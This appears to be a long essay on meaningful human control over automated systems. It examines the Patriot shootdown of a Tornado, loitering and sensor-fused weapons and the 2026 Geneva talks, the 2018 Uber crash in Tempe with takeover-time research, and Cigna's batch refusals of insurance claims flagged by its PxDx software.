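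The crew lacked other evidence that might have helped them identify the aircraft. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes them as operating "autonomously", meaning that they lacked full links with headquarters, not that the missile launched itself. It thought a fuller view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.

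Waiting might also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if a real missile had been coming, waiting could have killed the crew, and they had no good way to tell which risk was greater. A minute is enough time to press a button, but not to gather information that the battery isn't equipped to receive. The crew therefore failed the understanding condition through no obvious fault of their own, and the timing condition made that failure hard to correct.

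The crew were in control on the in-the-loop view, because the missile left only when they launched it. More accurately, they controlled the launch but had poor control over what the missile would hit. The inquiry found causes in the computer's criteria, the rules, the training, the missing equipment, a fault in the aircraft and the planning of its route. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot's shooting down of two friendly aircraft in that war as a real example of the accountability gap that people fear from autonomous weapons, although a human crew decided to fire on the Tornado.

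### Weapons that pick their targets after launch

Some weapons attack without anyone's approval at the time. Article 36's 2013 memorandum describes sensor-fused munitions, such as the SMArt 155 and the BONUS, which a commander fires over a chosen area. Sensors then scan for an object that matches a preset description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon homes in on the first match. The commander can't influence which object this is. The sensors respond to heat rather than military status, so a lorry, a tractor or a school bus could also match.

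These munitions are off the loop by the usual definitions, but the commander decides where they search, and they search only briefly before they explode or disable themselves. Article 36 treats these limits on area and time as a form of human control. If the area is small and fixed and the period is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there and to judge the danger to civilians.

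Israel's Harpy NG extends both limits. It can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to attack, and its operator doesn't have to do anything after activating it. A shell and a Harpy have the same place on a diagram of the loop, but a commander can know much more about the conditions in which the shell will strike than about those in which the Harpy will.

### How close to the attack a person must decide

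Horowitz and Scharre report that Asaro bases his demand for a human decision close to each attack on rights to human dignity in sources such as the Geneva Conventions. They also report that some people think the law already implies this requirement. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell has likewise argued that law and ethics require people to make lethal decisions in what she calls "near time".

Article 36 makes a legal argument for this side in its 2016 paper. The laws of war address human beings, and a machine that responds to heat patterns is running a process, not applying a rule. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, weigh the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and cancel or suspend the attack if it would be unlawful. Article 36 concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next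 unless a person makes a fresh legal judgement about each and can act on it.

Article 36's requirement is less strict than a demand to approve every shot, because it accepts that one attack can involve several strikes on several targets. It insists only that an attack have limits in space, time and purpose. Without them, a commander could approve a whole campaign as a single "attack" and never consider its parts. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to define an attack this broadly.

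Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object that the careful planning Roorda relies on helps much less with dynamic targeting, in which forces attack targets that turn up during an operation. Planning works well for a fixed target such as a bridge, but planners can't examine a target in advance if they don't know about it.

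### Wood's case for control before launch

Wood tries to specify how a person could control such a weapon in advance. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the policy loop, in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control requires a person in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Someone who knows this has several ways to narrow what the weapon might do. She can limit its range, its explosive charge and the time before it switches itself off. She can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their machines. She can require several sensors to agree before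 it attacks, raise the level of confidence it needs, or load a list of markings that it must not strike. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building also relies on similar precautions, since the grenade can't tell the people inside apart.

Wood calls a machine will-extending when a person has already decided what she wants and uses the machine to achieve it. She must know the machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to set suitable limits. A machine is will-offloading when people let its output replace their own judgement. Wood's main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets to soldiers who come to trust it more than themselves. People who defer to such software, Wood writes, "are not meaningfully controlling anything", even if they make every final decision to strike.

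This distinction leads to the opposite conclusions from the in-the-loop view. The button operator is in the loop but has given up her judgement, while a competent commander who sends out an anti-tank weapon with nobody watching it has used hers. Wood seems right about the operator, and right that control can exist without a last-moment decision. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell, but nobody concludes that they have no control over their fire. So control doesn't require "a place in the chain" if that means a place at the time of the attack.

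Wood also objects that requiring direct control over individual attacks would forbid defensive systems that armies have used for decades, some of which must react to incoming missiles faster than a person could. He adds that a weapon that scatters several warheads might count as making several attacks at once, none of which its user could foresee in detail. His point about speed is a good objection to requiring a person to approve each interception, but the one about warheads is weaker against Article 36's 2016 paper, which allows an attack to contain several strikes.

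### When the situation changes after launch

Wood imagines a combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14. Suppose she checks the square, finds only enemy tanks, and launches a weapon that will search it for nine hours. Two hours later, a building collapses and rescuers arrive with bulldozers, or the tank crews climb out and surrender, or the two sides agree to a ceasefire. She would stop the weapon if she could contact it, but she can't, so it continues its search.

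Wood replies that a commander who takes sensible precautions accepts that some risk remains, as a grenadier does. He adds that circumstances can change even between the firing of a bullet and its impact, and that no one ever has full control over outcomes. In his view, responsible use demands narrow limits of time and place anyway.

A weapon that searches for hours leaves far more time than a bullet does for circumstances to change after launch. Suppose that in any hour there is a 2% chance, independent of other hours, of a change in the square that would make the commander call off the attack. (The figure is invented.) A shell that lands after one minute has about one chance in 3,000 of arriving after such a change. For a weapon that searches for nine hours, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If the weapon covers a larger or busier area, where the hourly chance is 10%, it rises to 1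 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. In all these cases the commander takes the same care before launch and has no power afterwards, but that care gives less assurance the longer the weapon searches.

Article 36 reaches the same conclusion without figures. In equally complex environments, a user can predict less, and so controls less, when the weapon operates over a larger area or for a longer time. The user's goal may also change, and Roff and Moyes say that human control then requires the system to adopt the new one. After a ceasefire, the weapon in D-14 still carries out an intention that its commander no longer has.

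Wood's comparison with a thermostat, which he offers as an objection to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, has the same problem. He sets his office to 72°F, and a colleague whose medical condition makes the cold dangerous comes to a meeting. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason to warm the room, but Wood says it remains under his control, even if he can adjust it only early in the morning. If he forgot about his colleague, he says, the fault is his. But suppose the colleague arrives unannounced at noon. Wood hasn't forgotten anything and wants the room warmer, but he can't change the temperature until the next day. It seems natural to say that he controlled the temperature in the morning but doesn't at noon.

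Wood could answer that he can control a tool without controlling the result. He says that if he fired a gun blindly into the air, he would still have meaningful control over the gun and would be using it with gross negligence. That is plausible for the gun, because he can stop shooting. A commander can't stop an off-the-loop weapon, and Wood accepts that such systems may be "utterly outside of human control" during a deployment. The commander then resembles the driver who aimed his car down the hill and fell asleep. We can hold both responsible for what they set going, which serves one purpose of control. The other purpose, preventing harm, depends on whether their earlier precautions still fit the situation.

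Amoroso and Tamburrini make this precise with a definition from Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

1. If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

To know that she has this control, she must be confident that the real battlefield resembles her picture of it in the ways that matter. With a Harpy, she should be less confident, because the enemy may move a mobile radar from empty ground to a place beside a school during the nine hours. The definition also explains the case of the button operator. She controls whether the weapon fires, but if we count all the situations she can't tell apart as similar, none of her orders ensures that it hits an enemy.

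So Wood's argument succeeds for weapons that act soon after launch, in a small area where little is likely to change. It doesn't show that a competent user retains control of every weapon launched with suitable limits. Anti-tank mines, which he lists among the plainly acceptable cases of control at a distance, are a particular problem for his argument because a mine can outlast the war it was laid for.

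### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini look for a position between requiring a human to approve every shot and relying entirely on planning. They identify three roles for the human. As a "fail-safe actor", she prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", she meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon does something unlawful. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

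The button operator fills none of these roles. She can't recognise a malfunction, she lacks the knowledge that a war crime usually requires, and she doesn't consider anybody's life when she presses the button. The Patriot crew did make a real decision, but it was to destroy what they took to be a missile, and nobody decided to kill the two airmen.

The role of moral agent goes beyond the two purposes of control discussed earlier and is the most disputed. Robert Sparrow argues that when a machine launches an attack, no one decides whether the target should live or die, which is deeply disrespectful to that person. Susanne Burri answers that such a machine is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she confuses checking that a target is legitimate with valuing a human life. Yet a gunner who shells a position on a map may also know nothing about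 the individuals there. Sparrow's argument may show that some uses of machines are wrong, but it doesn't clearly show that nobody controls the machines.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt Noel Sharkey's five-level scale to turn the roles into rules. They would set a strict default and let states agree on exceptions that depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon works.

| Level | Who selects the target and attacks | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
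|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them | By agreed exception, such as targets that people chose during planning |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can veto | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as incoming shells |
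| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | Not allowed, unless space and time are so narrow that people in effect made the targeting decisions |

The exception for planned targets addresses the case of the rescuers in D-14. Planners have already made the main decision, and an operator only has to confirm that nothing has happened since to make the attack unlawful. This keeps much of the benefit of advance planning and adds someone who can respond if circumstances change.

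Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with Wood that limits set in advance can matter, but they disagree about how tight those limits must be. For example, an operator may fire a salvo of British Brimstone missiles at a particular line of tanks that she has identified, and the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini still count this as the highest level of human control. In another mode, the missile looks for any suitable target inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this mode lacks a link between her decision and the choice of target, though they call it a borderline case. Wood would probably accept it if the operator had good reason to expect only tanks inside the box. An earlier Brimstone that worked only in this mode didn't meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a version in which a person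 could select the target by laser.

The levels describe positions in the loop, so by themselves they share the weakness of the in-the-loop view. The Patriot crew were in effect at level 3, because the computer identified a target and they had to approve the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require designers to give operators information they can understand and an explanation of why the machine proposes a target. They want training to cover the weapon's known and likely limits, which the Patriot training did poorly. Their exception for defence against objects also needs care, because the computer's mistake led the Patriot crew to believe they were defending themselves against an object.

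### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Wood notes that the treaty's group of government experts has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. A 2025 draft would require a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it, which is close to the understanding condition.

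On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted by consensus a final report that contains elements for a possible international instrument but leaves its legal form undecided, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations. About a hundred states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

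The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the group has no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

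## The person behind the wheel of a car that drives itself

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether the symbol on their radar was real. Someone who supervises a self-driving car may have two or three seconds, after hours in which nothing went wrong. She is in the loop because she can brake or steer at any time. But her control of the car depends on whether she can notice a problem and respond in time, and on whether anyone could stay ready to do that for a whole shift.

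### Six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. If she steered, braked or accelerated, the automated system would switch off at once. At 9.58 p.m. the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

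The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
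| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 4.2 | Lidar (a laser sensor) classifies her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
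| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classified as a bicycle; predicted to stay still, then to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around it; system holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gently | Looking at the road |
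| 0.02 | Switches off | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never predicted where she was going. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

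Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed a one-second delay before any very hard braking. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the driver got no warning when it began. If the delay ended and the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

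Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other 3.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet drivers used to communicate with the system. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and a video service's records showed that her account had streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

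Nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Vasquez had about one second left when she looked up.

Prosecutors charged the Uber safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023).

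### The timing condition as an inequality

We can write the timing condition as

t(notice) + t(judge) + t(act) ≤ t(available)

The available time starts when the hazard becomes visible, or when the car asks for help, and ends at the last moment when the person's action could still prevent the harm. Suppose that the only remedy is to stop before reaching an obstacle. If D is the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed and a its rate of braking, then

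t(available) = D/v − v/(2a)

The first term is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed. The second is the time lost because the car needs some of that distance to stop.

The car in Tempe came out of a curve 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. An attentive driver might well not have seen Herzberg before then, since drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane. The car was travelling at 20 metres per second and could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, so a driver had 3.7 − 1.1 = 2.6 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. The NTSB allows only 1.9 seconds from the same point. It appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop, which is cautious, because a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time.

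By either figure, Vasquez had run out of time when she looked up. Even if she had braked fully at that instant, the car would have needed slightly more road to stop than it had left, although it would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

A supervisor also takes longer than an ordinary driver to judge the situation. An ordinary driver who sees someone crossing ahead knows that the car won't slow down unless she brakes, but a supervisor has seen the car brake by itself many times and may wait to see if it does so again. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. If an attentive operator had waited one second for the car to react, she would have had 1.6 seconds left by the first calculation and 0.9 by the NTSB's.

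### Takeover times at motorway speed

Researchers measure how quickly people can take over by putting them in a self-driving car, usually a simulated one, and then presenting a hazard or a request to take control. The takeover time runs from that moment until the person brakes, steers or presses a button, so it covers noticing, judging and starting to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The condition averages had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers would differ more.

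At 70 mph, the speed limit on British motorways, a car travels 31.3 metres per second. If a stationary lorry becomes visible 150 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 70 metres to stop. That leaves 80 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, for the driver to take over. The table shows what would happen at four takeover times from the meta-analysis.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Result |
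|---|---|---|
| 2.54 s (average without a handheld device) | 79 m | Stops just short of the lorry |
| 2.72 s (average of all conditions) | 85 m | Hits it at 19 mph |
| 3.61 s (average with a handheld device) | 113 m | Hits it at 48 mph |
| 4.17 s (one standard deviation above the overall average) | 130 m | Hits it at 59 mph |

A small delay matters a lot because the car keeps moving at full speed during it, which leaves less road for braking.

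These figures may be too pessimistic for an emergency. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster when they have less time. They took 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent conditions, which is quick enough to stop before the lorry. When people have longer, they often check their mirrors or adjust their position first, so a long takeover time can reflect caution rather than an inability to react faster.

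But other features of the studies probably make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. People in a simulator know that something is likely to happen. Many faced several takeovers in one session, and they responded about a second faster the second time than the first. The averages also exclude participants who never responded, although they would matter most on a motorway.

Drivers who take over quickly can still drive badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates shorter takeover times with harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and moderately higher crash rates. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, cites research in which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. A driver may therefore touch the wheel in time but lack the skill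 or awareness to avoid the hazard.

One remedy is to warn drivers earlier. Banks and colleagues report an experiment with warnings of four, six and eight seconds, in which drivers given eight seconds performed about as well as people who had been driving all along. At 70 mph, a car travels 250 metres in that time. The long-range radar on Uber's car reached at most 180 metres, so even if it had detected an obstacle at that distance, it would have given less than six seconds' warning at that speed.

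### Why monitoring wears down the capacity it needs

The inequality assumes that the driver is watching when the hazard appears. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the driver may not be. She observed that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must then watch for rare failures and deal with them, which is often harder than the original task.

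Bainbridge thought that this arrangement damages attention and skill. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may be a beginner again when she has to take over. She may have to take over only when something is wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may require the most spending on training.

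Later research on driving supports her point about attention. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked participants to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found watching demanding and stressful.

Watching over a machine also gets harder as the machine improves. People monitor an automated system less well because it seldom fails, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. It cites evidence from industrial control, air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and researchers find similar over-reliance among people who review a computer's advice. Each time a driver looks away and nothing happens, she has another reason to believe that looking away is safe. Vasquez had completed her 11-mile test route 73 times in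 automated mode, about 800 miles in all.

Other Uber operators looked at their phones too. Managers rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing cameras, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Until the autumn before the crash, each test car had carried a second employee, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that task to the driver and removed the second employee, who could have helped watch the road and might have told her to put the phone away.

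The evidence on skill is less direct. The one-second improvement that Zhang and colleagues found between a first and a second takeover suggests that practice matters, and drivers who seldom have to take over get little of it. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) describes a workshop where eleven invited experts feared that drivers would lose critical skills and proposed regular reassessment and more simulator training. The paper reports their opinions and does not measure any loss of skill.

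Vasquez doesn't seem to have lacked skill. The NTSB found that her training, experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had warned her that it was about to hand back control, and she had taken control three seconds later. She met the skill part of the capacity condition but failed the attention part.

Banks and colleagues conclude that a driver must stay "in the loop" at all times. In research on human performance, the phrase usually means that a person is paying attention and understands what the machine is doing. In that sense, Vasquez was out of the loop for most of the last six seconds, although her job, her seat and her pedals had not changed. Under the in-the-loop view, she was still in control throughout, which makes the view too permissive.

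The steering view avoids this mistake, since she was not directing the car. But it also denies control to an attentive operator with her hands above the wheel, who would have been in much the same position as Frankfurt's coasting driver. The view therefore fails to distinguish an attentive operator from an inattentive one, a difference that could have saved Herzberg's life.

### Drivers who feel safe

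Ordinary drivers now supervise cars too, usually without a test driver's training. SAE International, an engineering body that sets standards, classifies automated driving by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car asks. The workshop's experts thought drivers' control at both levels is often not meaningful. Some Level 2 drivers trust the car too much, and some don't know which mode it is in. The experts called it unrealistic to demand that Level 3 drivers step in when asked.

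Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, studied how Level 2 drivers describe the experience by reanalysing interviews with 99 people who were testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads. A program searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned safety or trust along with braking, accelerating, changing lanes or keeping in lane. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they treated as a measure of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

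They counted 37 mentions of feeling unsafe, and in every one the car had failed to do what the driver wanted. They also counted 54 mentions of feeling safe, but in 13 of these the car had still not done what the driver wanted. Some of those 13 drivers felt safe because they were ready to correct the car. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to quickly override any sudden braking. Others decided that the car had made the better choice. One was impressed when it changed into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later.

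A driver who feels safe because she keeps a foot on the pedal has a good reason to, since staying ready is part of what gives her control. Another driver may feel safe because she admires the car's choice of lane. She may be right about the lane, but her confidence could make her slower to step in when the car is wrong. How safe a driver feels is therefore a poor measure of how much control she has.

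The study can't show how common either attitude is, because it counts remarks rather than drivers, and because the original interviewers used social media to recruit people who had chosen to test the software. It also compares the car's behaviour only with the driver's wishes, but the tracking condition covers the reasons of everyone relevant, including a pedestrian who wants to cross the road safely.

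### Fault and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. When the system fails, people blame the nearest human, who had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company that built it. This is nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap, because someone does take the blame, but it is the wrong person or only one of several.

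Banks and colleagues write that if investigators examine each part of a car separately and find that it worked as designed, they are likely to put the accident down to human error. In 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car, on Autopilot, hit a lorry's trailer crossing the road. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. According to Banks and colleagues, the American road safety regulator concluded that human error was the primary cause. That finding does not explain why a system that needed constant supervision would run for so long without it.

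Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She was the only person convicted over the crash, though other people had designed the software that kept losing track of Herzberg and the one-second delay in braking, and had decided to turn off Volvo's emergency brakes and remove the second employee. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, had crossed unsafely.

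But Vasquez had a working brake, and she would have had time to use it if she had been watching. One can reasonably object that calling her a crumple zone excuses her too easily. She was about 39 minutes into the drive, and a television show was playing on her phone against her employer's rules, so her attention had not simply drifted after a long and uneventful shift. Her main job was to watch the road, and she knew the car was experimental. On this view, she gave up her control voluntarily, and people can be at fault for losing control as well as for misusing it. A driver who chooses to drink can't excuse a crash by saying she was too drunk to brake.

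Vasquez can't be fully defended by the usual reply that a role may ask for more attention than people can sustain, and that it is unfair to blame someone for failing to do the impossible. Even though nobody can watch perfectly for a whole shift, almost anybody can leave a television show switched off. The reply is much stronger against a company that relies on perfect watching. Suppose a conscientious operator watches the road 98% of the time and emergencies happen at random moments. There is then a 2% chance that she is looking away when any given emergency happens. If a fleet of such operators faces 50 emergencies, the chance that an operator is looking away during at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The company can expect this even if no operator has done anything wrong.

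Vasquez looked down 34% of the time, so the chance that she would be looking down in any given emergency was about one in three. The difference between 2% and 34% is a fair measure of what she did wrong, since the 2% is a limit of human attention that the people who design the job must allow for. Uber had already caught 18 operators with phones, so it had reason to expect worse than 2%, and her responsibility doesn't reduce its own.

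A driver at Level 3 would be a clearer case of a moral crumple zone. Suppose her car lets her read a message, then gives her 2.6 seconds to take over before it is too late to stop. If she needs 3.6 seconds, about the average for people holding a device, she will probably crash even though she followed all the rules. A law might still make her liable, but the experts at the 2025 workshop warned that naming someone as liable does not settle where the real responsibility lies.

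Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with changes that addressed several of these problems. It put two employees in each car again and limited each of them to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. New cameras alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software no longer delayed hard braking, and Volvo's emergency brakes stayed on. The company also cut its top test speed to 25 mph. At that speed, an attentive driver in Tempe would have had about six seconds over the same 74 metres, instead of 2.6.

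## The reviewer who signs off a computer's recommendations

A self-driving car keeps moving while its supervisor decides what to do, but most office software waits for a decision. When a program recommends that an insurer refuse a claim or that a company turn down an applicant, nothing happens until a reviewer signs off. She has the final say and could spend an hour on the file first, so on the in-the-loop view she is about as clearly in control as anyone could be.

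### Batches of refusals at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, carried out these reviews. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the program marked the claim for refusal. The doctors then signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims.

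According to company records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Two minutes on each would have taken her about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, so she could have stopped to think about any one claim but not about all of them.

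One of the claims she refused came from Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and only matches codes, without using algorithms or artificial intelligence. Patients have already been treated when PxDx checks a claim, and their doctors can resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna also said that its medical directors review the claims that don't match. The directors receive at most 50 of these claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled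 with factual errors'*.

Most of this reply concerns how much harm the process could do, not who controlled it. The 94% figure covers claims that no doctor sees. A doctor who signs whatever a simple list produces has no more control than one who signs whatever a neural network produces. The important disagreement is whether the doctors reviewed individual claims. If the average of 1.2 seconds is right, they can't have read much.

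Other people at Cigna did control the refusals. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, and his team drew up the list. In 2014 officials estimated that adding a test for nerve damage, which Cigna was then paying for in every case, would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. The doctors' signatures made it look as though someone else had made the decision, but these officials knew what the program would do and could change it, so the case leaves no responsibility gap of the kind that worries people about autonomous weapons.

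### What the courts have decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna in effect took the in-the-loop view, replying that it had kept this promise because, by the patients' own account, doctors used the program.

The judge rejected that defence in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan's requirement that a medical director decide isn't met if an algorithm decides and "a medical director pushes the button". He thought Cigna's reading conflicted with the plans' plain language, even if they gave Cigna discretion to interpret their terms.

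At that early stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. But he dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found no genuine dispute that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx.

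In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the California plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027.

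### Herbert, who cannot see the bias

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a human resources manager, Herbert, who has to fill a management post. If he rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, he is clearly to blame. If a fully automated system ranks her last and excludes her for the same reason, perhaps nobody is. In a third version, a program recommends rejecting April and Herbert makes the decision, but he can't see how the program reached its recommendation.

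The program might be biased without using April's race directly. It might give too much weight to her university, hobbies or postcode, which can stand in for race. Herbert sees only a low score, so he could spend all afternoon reviewing it and still not find out that it is unfair.

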